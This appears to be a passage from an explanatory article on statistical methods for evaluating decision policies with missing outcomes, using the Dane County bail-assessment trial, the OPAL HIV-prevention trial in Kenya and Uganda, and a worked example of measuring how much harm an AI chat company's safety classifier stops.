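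The two errors may not be equally bad. If one needless bail does ℓ times as much harm as one missed risk, the total change in harm is −10 − 30ℓ, which is an improvement for any ℓ. If the PSA had simply made the judge more lenient, with 10 more missed risks and 30 fewer needless bails, the change would be 10 − 30ℓ, which is an improvement only if ℓ is above one third.

This method works even if the judge uses any private information, or sets bail for every person of a certain kind. Missing at random and positivity don't have to hold for the judge's decisions, only for the assignment of the PSA, which the researchers controlled.

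The drawback is a cruder definition of a correct decision, which counts bail for a risky person as correct even though that person would commit a crime anyway. In Imai and colleagues' data, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail without the PSA still committed a new crime. Imai and colleagues' strata separate risky from preventable cases, but Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this requires stronger assumptions.

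The chat company could use the same subtraction. If it assigned requests to the old or new classifier at random, each group would contain about the same number of harmful requests per 1,000. Each extra harmful request that reviewers caught would then mean one fewer missed, and the company could rule out worse user behaviour as the reason for a rise in confirmed harms. It would still need a random audit to express the gain as a share of all harmful requests.

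### What showing the PSA changed

The judge paid some attention to the PSA. Decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

Accuracy did not clearly improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in missed risks, needless bail or the two combined. This was true overall and separately for white people, non-white people, men and women. They show the 95% intervals only in a graph, but the counts in Imai and colleagues' earlier data give a good idea of the precision:

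| Per 1,000 cases | Change with PSA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed risks | −11 | −48 to +27 |
| Needless bail | −7 | −52 to +38 |
| All errors | −17 | −90 to +55 |

These are simple differences between the groups, not adjusted for arrestees' characteristics. The interval for all errors includes both the improvement of 40 per 1,000 in the invented example and a harmful effect of the same size. A trial would need roughly 13,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by this method. The available data cover only about 40% of the cases in the Dane County trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final findings.

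They also looked for types of case in which the judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were relatively high and the PSA also included a warning of violence. Compared with never showing the PSA, this rule would reduce the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

### When the subtraction fails

The subtraction requires L to be the same in both groups. Randomisation makes the people comparable, but the PSA must also affect their behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Suppose the judge tells people about their high scores, and this deters 20 per 1,000 from reoffending. L is then 20 higher in the PSA group. The records in the table would be consistent with a fall in needless bail of only 10 per 1,000, but the subtraction would still give 30.

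Imai and colleagues think arrestees probably didn't know or care whether the judge had a printout. Other release conditions seem a more serious concern, because the judge could also order monitoring, drug testing or staying away from certain people, and both analyses ignore these orders. If the PSA led the judge to order more monitoring, people released on a signature bond would face different conditions in each group and might behave differently.

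The method also assumes that cases don't affect one another, so the judge's decision in one case must not depend on whether earlier cases came with a PSA. The researchers used only each person's first case, and they report evidence consistent with this assumption. But the same judge decided cases with and without a PSA, and could have applied lessons from the PSA to cases that lacked one. That would make decisions in the two groups more alike and hide some of the PSA's effect.

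An AI company would often find these requirements harder to meet, because blocked users may reword their requests. If the company randomises individual requests, a reworded one may go to the other classifier, and the two groups of requests will no longer be independent.

### Bounding an algorithm that never decided a case

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Researchers can still calculate its recommendation for everyone, and compare it with what the judge did. Suppose the judge in the invented court, working without the PSA, made these decisions:

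| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Cases | Reoffend on signature bond | Don't reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 500 | 80 | 420 |
| Release | Bail | 100 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bail | Release | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Bail | Bail | 200 | Unknown | Unknown |

When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In the 200 cases where only the algorithm recommends bail, following it would avoid 60 missed risks but add 140 needless bail decisions, a net increase of 80 errors. In the 100 cases where only the judge sets bail, nobody knows how the people would have behaved on a signature bond. The algorithm would make 100 more errors than the judge if all of them would have reoffended, and 100 fewer if none would have. Across all cases, the algorithm alone would make between 20 fewer and 180 more errors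 than the judge.

The subtraction can't remove this uncertainty because no group of cases shows what happens when people go free on the algorithm's recommendation and against the judge's decision. But data from the group with the PSA can reduce it. Suppose that in this group the judge releases 540 of the 600 people for whom the algorithm recommends release, and that 100 of them reoffend and 440 don't. Then between 100 and 160 of the 600 would reoffend if all were released. Randomisation makes the 600 comparable across groups, so the same range applies to the group without the PSA. There, 80 of the people the judge released reoffended, so 20 to 80 of the 100 unseen people would have reoffended if released. The algorithm alone would make between 20 and 140 more errors than the judge. The bounds now exclude zero, without any assumption about why the judge set bail.

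A longer preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the real trial, the judge, working without the PSA, granted signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail and set bail for 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond. The bounds show that the algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge did. The difference in missed risks was generally not statistically significant.

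Whether the algorithm was worse overall depends on how the two errors are weighted. For new crime, the judge was clearly better if one needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed risk. If the errors are equally bad, the result for all arrestees together is ambiguous, although the algorithm was clearly less accurate for non-white arrestees. The 1.78 threshold drops to 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The algorithm was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

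The paper also tests Llama3, an open-weight language model. The prompt contained the same facts about each person that go into the PSA and told the model to decide as a Dane County judge. Llama3 would have imposed more needless bail than the judge in every subgroup, and its overall error rate was higher too. The test used one prompt and a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. The comparison was also unequal, because the judge could read the police account and hear the lawyers.

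### When the judge knows more than the record

Bounds that allow for any behaviour among the unseen people are often too wide to be useful, while missing at random is usually too optimistic. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the analyst choose a position between these extremes. The analyst sets a limit on how much the risk of unseen people can differ from that of seen people with the same record. The overall risk for people with that record is

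risk if seen + share unseen × (risk if unseen − risk if seen)

In the invented court without the PSA, the judge set bail for 30% of people, and 20% of those released reoffended. If we ignore differences in people's records and assume outcomes are missing at random, 20% of the people given bail would also have reoffended had they been released, so 240 of the 300 bail decisions would be needless. If the judge was good at spotting danger and the people given bail were twice as risky as those released, 40% of them would have reoffended. The overall risk would then be 20% + 30% × (40% − 20%), or 26%, and 180 bail decisions would be needless.

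The analyst can also work backwards to find the *breakdown* point, which is how much people with unseen outcomes must differ from those with seen outcomes before a conclusion stops holding. For example, using only the group without the PSA, the analyst can conclude that the algorithm alone would make more errors than the judge if more than 10 of the 100 people whom only the judge would detain would have reoffended. Among people whom both would release, 16% reoffended. For the conclusion to fail, the people for whom the judge set bail would have to be at most 0.63 times as risky as those released with the same recommendation. This seems unlikely unless the judge was worse than chance at spotting danger among these people.

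Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, which sees repayment only from people who take out a loan. If unseen differences between applicants are ignored, the credit score they studied seems more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large these differences would have to be for this gap in accuracy to disappear, and left it to people who know the lending process to judge whether differences that large are plausible.

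Other data can help set the limits. For example, a lender may know whether a rejected applicant defaulted on a credit card. This helps if card defaults match loan defaults equally often among accepted and rejected applicants with the same record. When courts assign judges at random, comparing judges also helps. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 people and 180 reoffend, while a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 similar people and 80 reoffend. The strict judge's records alone put the number who would reoffend if all were released between 80 and 480 per 1,000. The lenient judge's records narrow this to between 180 and 280.

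*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows when differences between judges can give an exact answer. Its formula divides the extra reoffenders by the extra releases. Here that gives 100 ÷ 300, or 333 per 1,000, which is outside the range that the lenient judge's records allow. The formula fails because it treats the people whom only the lenient judge releases as typical of everyone, when the strict judge had reason to think they were dangerous. It is correct only if the unrecorded facts that make judges disagree are unrelated to risk, an assumption Chen and colleagues consider too strong.

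Sometimes an analyst can find a better algorithm without learning the missing outcomes. Suppose an algorithm recommends bail for a certain type of person, but judges released 80 out of 100 people of that type, and 10 of those 80 reoffended. Even if all 20 people who weren't released would have reoffended, releasing everyone would be wrong 30 times, while setting bail for everyone would be wrong 70 times.

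Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this reasoning into a general test of accuracy and fairness. They measure accuracy separately for two groups, such as racial groups, and measure unfairness by the gap between the groups in how often the algorithm makes a given decision. They then assume that the existing algorithm was right about every unseen case, which is the most favourable assumption for it. If another algorithm is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it must be better whatever the missing outcomes are. When the existing algorithm fails the test, their method constructs such an alternative. If it passes, it might be among the best available, but confirming this requires further assumptions. Determining the exact trade-off between accuracy and fairness requires outcomes to be missing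 at random.

The October 2026 draft does not yet apply its method to real data. The method also requires some recorded outcomes, both good and bad, for every kind of case. Judges who disagree may produce such data, but a classifier that flags requests at a fixed threshold does not unless the company adds a random audit.

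## The OPAL trial of HIV prevention and two-stage targeted estimation

The OPAL trial in Kenya and Uganda compares two invitations to a clinic that offers medication to prevent HIV. A better invitation should bring in more people, and researchers find out whether someone is at risk of HIV only if that person comes. The policy therefore affects who is observed, whereas in Dane County every arrested person went before the judge whether or not the judge saw the PSA.

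*Influence of alcohol-serving venue characteristics on yield of HIV status-neutral screening* (Litunya, Beesiga and colleagues, 2026) describes the fieldwork for OPAL (Outreach and Prevention at ALcohol venues). Staff mapped every place that sold alcohol, most of them unlicensed, in eight rural communities and visited each one twice at its busiest times. They gave customers and workers cards for free screening at the local clinic. The researchers grouped nearby venues into clusters and randomly assigned each cluster to one of two cards. One card offered only HIV testing, while the other also offered checks for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, malaria and tuberculosis. People who tested negative for HIV could start pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medication that prevents infection, on the same day.

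According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Outreach and Prevention at ALcohol Venues in East Africa Study*, the investigators had already developed the multi-disease approach to recruit more than 2,000 people from drinking venues and wanted to know whether it would also get more people to use HIV prevention.

Nakato and colleagues built their statistical framework for this trial. They ask how PrEP uptake among everyone at risk would differ if all the clusters received the multi-disease card instead of the HIV card. This focus population includes people who threw the card away.

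### Who came to the clinic

Staff handed out 9,375 cards, and 7,744 people (83%) came for screening. Of the 6,124 who did not have HIV, 2,285 said they were at risk or expected to be within three months. If each card went to a different person, 1,631 people did not come. Any number of them could have been at risk, so the focus population contained between 2,285 and 3,916 people.

The people who stayed away were probably different from those who came to the clinic. The odds of coming were about half as high for people from venues with rooms for sex work (odds ratio 0.52) and were also lower for people from venues with condoms on site (0.76). Among people without HIV who came, those from venues with condoms had 1.25 times the odds of reporting risk. People from venues with more barmaids were also less likely to come and more likely to report risk if they did. The clinic therefore saw too few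 people from some of the riskier venues, so risk was probably lower in the screened group than among all card recipients.

These figures combine both cards, so they don't show which one worked better. The trial ended in March 2025. Syfrah (2023), a website that copies the trial's registry entry and has updated its copy since 2023, lists results as posted on 11 March 2026. The investigators do not appear to have published a paper comparing the two cards yet. The OPAL poster listed in UCSF CFAR's *Summary of UCSF and CFAR/ARI Partner Abstracts at CROI 2026* (2026), for example, is about which prevention services people at the venues prefer.

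The registered outcome also differs from the one in Nakato and colleagues' framework. It is the share of HIV-negative adults given a card, whether or not they are at risk, who start PrEP or a similar medication for use after exposure. A result for that group would not directly give the effect among people at risk.

### The counterfactual strata effect

Write R = 1 if a person is at risk, C = 1 if the person comes to be screened, and Y = 1 if the person starts PrEP. Y(a) is the potential outcome under card a. For one cluster,

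uptake(a) = P(Y(a) = 1 | R = 1)

and the total effect is

total effect = average over clusters of [uptake(multi-disease) − uptake(HIV-focused)]

This is a counterfactual strata effect because R defines the group and is unknown for anyone who stays away. A person at risk who stays away counts as not having started PrEP. A card can therefore raise uptake by bringing more people in, by making those who come more willing to start, or both.

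Nakato and colleagues stress that this is not a principal stratum effect, such as the effect among people who would come whichever card they received. That group excludes everyone who comes only because of the multi-disease card.

The two kinds of group also differ in what a researcher could find out about them. Staff could learn who was at risk by persuading a random sample of the people who stayed away to be screened, but they still would not know who would have come with the other card, because each person received only one.

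### Stage one: uptake within a cluster

Two-stage TMLE begins by estimating uptake separately in each cluster. By the definition of conditional probability,

uptake = P(Y = 1 and R = 1) ÷ P(R = 1)

Nobody can start PrEP without being screened and found to be at risk. So everyone with Y = 1 also has R = 1, and the formula becomes

uptake = P(started PrEP) ÷ P(at risk)

The numerator is simple to calculate because the clinic knows who started PrEP, and everyone who stayed away counts as zero. Only the denominator involves missing data, because the clinic doesn't know how many of the people who stayed away were at risk.

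Here is an invented cluster of 200 people, half from quiet bars and half from busy ones:

| | Quiet bars | Busy bars | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a card | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Screened | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Found to be at risk | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Started PrEP | 8 | 14 | 22 |

Counting only people known to be at risk gives an uptake of 22 out of 44, or 50%, but leaves out people at risk who stayed away. A better estimate applies the 37% risk rate among screened people to all 200, which gives about 73 people at risk and an uptake of 30%. The figure of 73 is still too low, because people from busy bars were both more likely to be at risk and less likely to come.

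Suppose instead that outcomes are missing at random within each type of bar. Then 25% of people from quiet bars and 60% of people from busy bars are at risk, or 85 people in all, and uptake is 22 out of 85, or 26%. In symbols, with W for the recorded features, the denominator is

P(at risk) = E[ P(R = 1 | C = 1, W) ]

The inner part is the risk among screened people with features W. The outer part averages that risk over everyone in the cluster, including people who were not screened.

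Doing this separately in each cluster avoids the bias that comes from controlling for reach in a regression. Everyone in a cluster received the same card, so there is no difference between cards to remove, and the analyst can correct for who came without losing the benefit of bringing more people in. This also allows the relationship between people's features and their attendance to vary from cluster to cluster.

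### The TMLE correction, step by step

With one feature and two types of bar, simple averages are enough. Real data have many features, so the analyst must use a model to predict risk. Nakato and colleagues use Super Learner, which combines several prediction methods, and then correct its predictions with TMLE. The correction is easiest to follow if the first model predicts poorly, so suppose it ignores the type of bar.

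1. The analyst trains the model on screened people and predicts the risk for everyone. It gives all 200 people a risk of 36.7%, which adds up to 73.3 people at risk.

2. The analyst estimates each person's chance of being screened, which is 80% for quiet bars and 40% for busy ones. Each screened person from a quiet bar then stands for 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 people, and each one from a busy bar stands for 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5.

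3. The analyst compares the predictions with what screening found. At busy bars, the model predicts 14.7 people at risk among the 40 screened, but there were 24, so it is 9.3 too low. At quiet bars, it predicts 29.3 among the 80 screened, but there were 20, so it is 9.3 too high. These errors cancel in the raw data, but they don't cancel after weighting. The shortfall becomes 23.3 people and the excess 11.7, so the model is missing 11.7 people at risk.

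4. The analyst shifts the predictions until the weighted errors add up to zero. The shift is on the log-odds scale, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. If p is the old prediction and g the chance of being screened, the new prediction p* satisfies

   log-odds(p*) = log-odds(p) + ε ÷ g

The analyst fits the single number ε (epsilon) to the data from the screened people. Here ε is about 0.13, which moves the predictions to 40.5% for quiet bars and 44.5% for busy ones.

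5. The analyst averages the new predictions over all 200 people. The result is 42.5%, or 85 people at risk.

The corrected predictions are still poor for each type of bar, where they should be 25% and 60%, but their average is right. The method is called "targeted" because it corrects the one number the analyst needs without repairing the whole model.

The example also shows half of a property called *double robustness*. The risk model was wrong, but the estimate was still right because the screening probabilities were right. A correct risk model would also be enough. If it correctly predicts 25% and 60%, there are no errors to correct within either type of bar, so the weights don't matter. The analyst could wrongly assume that everyone had a 60% chance of being screened and would still get 85. If both models ignore the type of bar, the answer stays at 73.3.

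Double robustness protects against badly built models, but not against facts that nobody recorded. Suppose 80% of the people from busy bars who stayed away were at risk, compared with 60% of those who came. The true number at risk would be 97, and uptake would be 23%. TMLE would still estimate 85 at risk, even if both models fit the recorded data perfectly.

### Stage two: comparing the clusters

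Stage two treats each cluster's estimated uptake as a single observation. The simplest estimate of the total effect is the average uptake in clusters with the multi-disease card minus the average in clusters with the HIV card, which is a fair comparison because the clusters were randomised.

Nakato and colleagues also adjust for features of the clusters to make the estimate more precise. If clusters with younger people have higher uptake, and the multi-disease group happens to get more of them, adjusting for age removes some of that accidental difference. They do this with a second TMLE, at the cluster level. They first predict each cluster's uptake, then correct the predictions using the probability of receiving each card.

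The researchers list the candidate adjustments in advance and use cross-validation to choose the combination with the smallest estimated variance. This guards against an analyst trying many adjustments and keeping the most pleasing result, which would be cheating even if unintentional. The list always includes the option of not adjusting. The researchers recommend that each candidate adjust for only one feature when there are few clusters.

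The confidence interval comes from the *influence curve*, which measures how far each cluster pulls the estimate away from its target. If J is the number of clusters and IC is a cluster's value on this curve, then approximately

estimate − target = average of IC over the J clusters

standard error = √(variance of IC ÷ J)

For the unadjusted comparison, with half the clusters in each group, a multi-disease cluster's value is twice the result of its uptake minus its group's average. For an HIV-card cluster, the sign is reversed.

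Suppose four clusters with the multi-disease card have uptakes of 26%, 30%, 30% and 34%, and four with the HIV card have uptakes of 22%, 24%, 26% and 28%. The averages are 30% and 25%, so the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. The influence curve values are −8, 0, 0 and 8 for the first group and 6, 2, −2 and −6 for the second. Their variance is 29.7, which gives a standard error of √(29.7 ÷ 8), or 1.9 points. Nakato and colleagues recommend a t-distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom to account for the small number of clusters, which gives a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.7 points. With 80 clusters and the same spread, the interval would run from 3.9 to 6.1.

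The number of people doesn't appear in these formulas. Ten times as many people per cluster would make each cluster's estimated uptake more precise, but only more clusters can average out the real differences between them, such as the attitude of the local clinic's staff. The formulas also assume that clusters are independent. If clusters influence one another, for example through a shared model that learns from all of them, a trial with 80 clusters contains less information than the formulas imply.

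Random errors from stage one need no separate treatment, since they increase the spread of the clusters' estimated uptakes and so widen the interval. But a bias that affects every cluster shifts the estimate without widening the interval.

### What the method assumes

| Assumption | Meaning in OPAL |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance alone decides which card a cluster gets. |
| Independent clusters | One cluster's card does not affect people in another cluster. |
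| Fixed focus population | The card does not change who is at risk. |
| Missing at random | Among people in a cluster with the same recorded features, being at risk does not affect who comes. |
| Positivity | Every kind of person in every cluster has some chance of coming. |
| Accurate screening | The clinic correctly identifies who is at risk. |
| No PrEP without screening | Only people whom the clinic has found to be at risk start PrEP, and the records include all of them. |
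| One route from screening to PrEP | Screening affects uptake only by establishing that a person is at risk. |
| Adequate models | The risk model or the screening model is right in each cluster. For a valid interval, both must also approach their targets quickly enough as clusters grow. |
| Large clusters | Clusters are large compared with their number, and people within them do not depend on one another too strongly. |

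The published causal model includes the assumption about a single route, but the stage-one formula doesn't use it. An extension of the method drops the assumption of a fixed focus population.

Some of the others look doubtful in OPAL. Risk is self-reported, and a person who denies it at the clinic counts as not at risk. Litunya and colleagues say staff referred everyone who tested negative to prevention services, including people who reported no risk. If some of those people started PrEP, the numerator would include people who are not in the denominator.

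The missing-at-random assumption is the most concerning. Nakato and colleagues suggest adjusting for age, sex, alcohol use, mobility, socio-economic status and features of the venue, such as rooms for sex work. They also allow adjusting for features of a person's friends or household. But Litunya and colleagues report that when staff gave out a card, they recorded the person's sex, estimated age and country, and usually whether the person was a customer or a worker. Staff asked people who came to the clinic about wages, marriage and drinking, so an analyst can't adjust for drinking if nobody recorded it for the people who stayed away.

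The two cards might also attract different people. An offer of HIV testing may appeal mainly to people who are worried about HIV, while an offer of several tests may appeal to everyone. Suppose two clusters each have 200 people, of whom 80 are at risk, and no recorded features explain who comes:

| | HIV card | Multi-disease card |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 100 | 150 |
| Found to be at risk | 50 | 60 |
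| Estimated number at risk | 100 | 80 |
| Started PrEP | 20 | 24 |
| Estimated uptake | 20% | 30% |
| True uptake | 25% | 30% |

The estimated effect is 10 points, twice the true effect of 5. In the HIV-card cluster, people at risk were more likely to come, so the analyst overestimates how many of those who stayed away were at risk.

Randomisation provides a partial check, because it should give the two groups of clusters about the same proportion of people at risk. The estimates here are 50% and 40%. If a gap like this persisted across many clusters, it would mean either that people were not missing at random or that the card had changed who was at risk. With few clusters, the gap could easily be chance. The check would also miss a bias that was equally large under both cards.

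Randomisation also makes the direction of the effect easier to learn than its size. In the example, 10% of people given the HIV card started PrEP, compared with 12% of those given the other card. That comparison doesn't require knowing how many people were at risk, because the number is the same in both clusters, much as the unknown number of law-abiding people cancelled in Dane County. The analyst needs the denominator to turn a gain of 2 points among all card recipients into 5 points among people at risk. (If clusters vary a lot in risk, the match between the two figures is only approximate.)

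OPAL's high attendance limits how far a wrong assumption can bias the estimate. Status is unknown for only 17% of card recipients, whereas a safety classifier that flags one request in a hundred leaves the status of the other 99 to be estimated.

### Simulated trials

Nakato and colleagues also tested the two-stage method on their simulated trials, where the true effect was 4.28 points. They ran 1,000 trials for each number of clusters (20, 30, 50 and 70), with about 200 people per cluster. Their formulas imply that about 43% of people came in with one strategy and 48% with the other, which left far more statuses missing than in OPAL.

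These are the results with 70 clusters:

| Method | Average estimate (points) | Intervals containing the true effect | Trials finding a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression among screened people, adjusted | 0.73 | 52.2% | 5.9% |
| Single-stage TMLE among people known to be at risk | 1.57 | 53.5% | 19.6% |
| Starters ÷ screened people, by cluster | 0.70 | 52.4% | 7.9% |
| Starters ÷ people known to be at risk, by cluster | −1.73 | 13.5% | 14.0% |
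| Ratio with an unadjusted denominator | 2.73 | 74.8% | 62.2% |
| Ratio with TMLE in stage one only | 4.26 | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| Full two-stage TMLE | 4.23 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The single-stage TMLE uses the same kind of correction as the full method but is still badly biased, because it includes only people known to be at risk. So the choice of group matters more here than how sophisticated the estimator is. Dividing by even a crude estimate of everyone at risk moves the average from −1.73 to 2.73. Adjusting that estimate for differences between people who came and people who didn't removes nearly all of the remaining bias.

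The second TMLE mainly adds precision. With 50 clusters, it raises the share of trials that detect the effect from 81.8% to 90.1%. With 20 clusters, or about 4,000 people, even the full method detects the effect only 40.5% of the time. Its average interval runs from −0.63 to 8.94 points with 20 clusters and from 2.05 to 6.41 points with 70.

The researchers also simulated trials in which the strategy had no effect on screening or on PrEP. Full two-stage TMLE wrongly found an effect in 3.8% to 5.0% of these trials, within the 5% that a 95% interval allows. But the biased methods' estimates also averaged close to zero, because their bias arises when a strategy changes who comes for screening. Companies often check an experiment by giving both groups the same policy and confirming that the analysis finds no difference, but that check would not reveal this bias.

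The simulated data satisfy the method's assumptions. The simulation calculates each person's chance of coming to the clinic from the strategy, their recorded features and some characteristics of the cluster, without using their risk status. Everyone has a reasonable chance of coming, and screening is always accurate. The simulations are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, and that the common alternatives fail even then. They can't show how it would perform if people at risk avoided the clinic for unrecorded reasons.

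### When the policy changes who is at risk

A visit to the clinic could lead someone to drink less or have fewer partners, and the multi-disease card might cause more visits. Nakato and colleagues therefore extend the framework to let the card affect who is at risk. Uptake under card a becomes

uptake(a) = P(Y(a) = 1 | R(a) = 1)

where R(a) is whether the person would be at risk under that card.

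The calculation hardly changes. Within a cluster, the analyst still divides the share who started PrEP by the estimated share at risk. The adjustment can now include features measured after people received the card, written L, such as later drinking or travel:

P(at risk) = E[ P(R = 1 | C = 1, W, L) ]

In a pooled regression, adjusting for later drinking could remove part of the card's effect, since the card may have changed how much people drink. Stage one avoids this because everyone in the cluster got the same card. The missing-at-random assumption is also more plausible, because the analyst can adjust for recent events that affected both risk and attendance. However, the published simulations cover only the simpler case.

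The meaning of the effect changes more than the calculation does, because the people at risk under one card may not be those at risk under the other. Suppose 100 people in a cluster would be at risk with the HIV card, and 40 of them would start PrEP. With the multi-disease card, advice at the clinic leads 20 of those 40 to change their behaviour so that they are no longer at risk. Of the 80 people still at risk, 28 start PrEP. Uptake falls from 40% to 35%, which looks like harm, even though the number of people at risk who don't start PrEP falls from 60 to 52.

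The estimate of −5 points correctly describes uptake among the people at risk under each card but is a poor guide to which card is better. A programme that might change the focus population should also report how many people are at risk under each policy and how many of them remain unprotected. A principal stratum effect among people who would be at risk under both cards would compare the same people but leave out the 20 who benefited most.

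### An earlier use in tuberculosis research

Researchers have used counterfactual strata effects before, including to study what share of all people with HIV have the virus under control. In *Blurring cluster randomized trials and observational studies*, Nugent, Marquez and colleagues (2022) applied two-stage TMLE to tuberculosis infection in rural Uganda. Their study, SEARCH-TB, was part of a 32-community trial in which people in some communities were offered yearly HIV testing, and treatment if they tested positive. The researchers wanted to know whether the intervention also reduced new tuberculosis infections.

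The focus population was people without tuberculosis infection at the start, and the outcome was infection a year later. Both were partly unknown. The researchers could afford to test only a sample of people in nine communities, and they deliberately included more people with HIV. Some people in the sample missed the first skin test and others missed the second. The stage-one formula was therefore

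new infections = P(infected later and uninfected at first) ÷ P(uninfected at first)

Unlike in OPAL, the numerator also needed correcting, since nobody knew the later status of people who missed the second test.

Under assumptions that Nugent and colleagues call unrealistic, the programme seemed to raise new infections by 18% (95% interval from a 15% reduction to a 63% increase). When they accounted for the sampling, the missing tests and the dependence among people in the same community, they instead found a 27% reduction (interval from 8% to 43%).

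Nobody knows the true effect here, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that the second estimate is right. The correction for sampling is hard to dispute, because the researchers had chosen to include more people with HIV. The correction for missed tests depends on having recorded the reasons people missed them.

Nine communities are also very few for stage two. Nugent and colleagues discuss treating smaller areas within a community as independent once the analyst adjusts for their recorded features. This gives more units and narrower intervals, but the researchers had randomised whole communities, so the analysis becomes like that of an observational study. Its result depends on whether the researchers recorded whatever made neighbouring areas alike.

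Cluster trials often have few clusters or missing data. Nugent and colleagues cite a review in which 37% of cluster trials had fewer than 20 clusters. In another review, 93% of cluster trials had missing data, and 55% of those analysed only the people with complete records.

### Small clusters, individual randomisation and rollouts without randomisation

Fitting a separate model in every cluster requires enough people in each. If a cluster has 20 people and only two from busy bars were screened, their answers determine the estimate for everyone in the cluster from a busy bar. If none were screened, the cluster's data can't be used to estimate that group's risk. The problem gets worse as the analyst adjusts for more features, but adjusting for more features usually makes the missing-at-random assumption more believable. Nakato and colleagues are working on ways to combine clusters that received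 the same strategy when individual clusters have too little data. This would require assuming that people's features relate to risk and screening similarly across the combined clusters, an assumption the current method avoids.

The method also doesn't apply directly when researchers randomise individuals, because there are no natural clusters to analyse separately. Pooling everyone brings back the problem of adjusting for screening. Nakato and colleagues suggest dividing the people who received each strategy into artificial clusters and weighting the results. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it in the published simulations.

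If nobody randomises the policy, the analyst must also account for differences between the clusters that adopted it and those that didn't. Clinics that volunteer for a new outreach programme may have more staff or better links with local people, so their uptake might have been higher even without the programme. Stage one would still correct for who came to each clinic, but stage two would have to adjust for every important reason why some clinics adopted the programme. With 20 clinics, an analyst could adjust for only a few of these reasons. Nakato and colleagues plan to extend the method to policies that aren't randomised.

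## A safety classifier for a language model: the two-stage estimate worked through

A company that runs a chat assistant could evaluate a new safety classifier much as OPAL evaluates a new invitation card. It would assign each customer's workspace to the old or the new classifier at random, estimate the share of harmful requests that reviewers stop in each workspace, and then compare the two groups. The parts of the two-stage estimate correspond as follows:

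| Part of the estimate | OPAL | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Recruitment card | Classifier and its rule for sending requests to review |
| Cluster | Group of nearby venues | Customer's workspace |
| Focus population | People at risk of HIV | Harmful requests |
| Reached | Screened at the clinic | Reviewed |
| Outcome | Starts PrEP | Harm stopped |

A company may run more than one classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a set of Claude models used as classifiers to monitor conversations for different kinds of violation at the same time. In such a system, a request would count as reached if any classifier sent it to review.

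### Ten thousand requests

In this invented example, two workspaces, one under each policy, send 10,000 requests each. The company uses the topic and the account's history to rate 8,000 of each workspace's requests as low-risk and 2,000 as high-risk. In each workspace, 1% of the low-risk requests and 20% of the high-risk ones are harmful, for a total of 480. Reviewers stop only 75% of the harm they find under either policy, because some users act on the answer before a reviewer sees it.

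| | Low-risk | High-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| Old policy: reviewed | 400 (5%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1,400 |
| Old policy: harms found | 4 | 200 | 204 |
| Old policy: harms stopped | 3 | 150 | 153 |
| New policy: reviewed | 1,600 (20%) | 1,600 (80%) | 3,200 |
| New policy: harms found | 16 | 320 | 336 |
| New policy: harms stopped | 12 | 240 | 252 |

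The old policy stops 31.9% of all harm and the new one 52.5%, so the total effect is 20.6 percentage points.

The company sees only the reviewed requests, so it has to estimate the 480. Under the old policy, 4 of the 400 reviewed low-risk requests and 200 of the 1,000 reviewed high-risk ones are harmful. Applying those rates to every request of each kind gives 80 + 400, or 480. The new policy's reviews give the same total, and dividing harms stopped by 480 gives the right share for each policy. Two simpler calculations give the wrong answer:

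| Harms stopped, divided by | Old policy | New policy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms found | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| All harmful requests, from unadjusted prevalence | 10.5% | 24.0% | 13.5 points |
| All harmful requests, adjusted for risk rating | 31.9% | 52.5% | 20.6 points |

The unadjusted calculation assumes that unreviewed requests are harmful as often as reviewed ones. The resulting prevalence estimates are 14.6% under the old policy and 10.5% under the new one, but the true prevalence is 4.8% under both. Both estimates are too high because reviewers see a disproportionate number of high-risk requests. The old policy's estimate is further off because its reviews are more concentrated on those requests.

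Harm is usually much rarer than HIV risk was in OPAL, which makes small clusters harder to use. If 1% of requests are harmful, a workspace that sends 100 requests has a 37% chance of sending no harmful ones, and the share of harm stopped there is then undefined. The company could avoid most such cases by combining small workspaces before it assigns policies. It would also have to decide whether a workspace with three harmful requests should count as much as one with 300. Nakato and colleagues weight clusters equally in their main definition of the effect but allow weighting by size, which would suit a company that cares about the total amount of harm.

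### When unreviewed requests are worse

The missing-at-random assumption is harder to defend for a safety classifier than for a clinic invitation, because the classifier is meant to make harmful requests more likely to reach a reviewer. The assumption holds only if the recorded features include everything that influenced which requests were reviewed.

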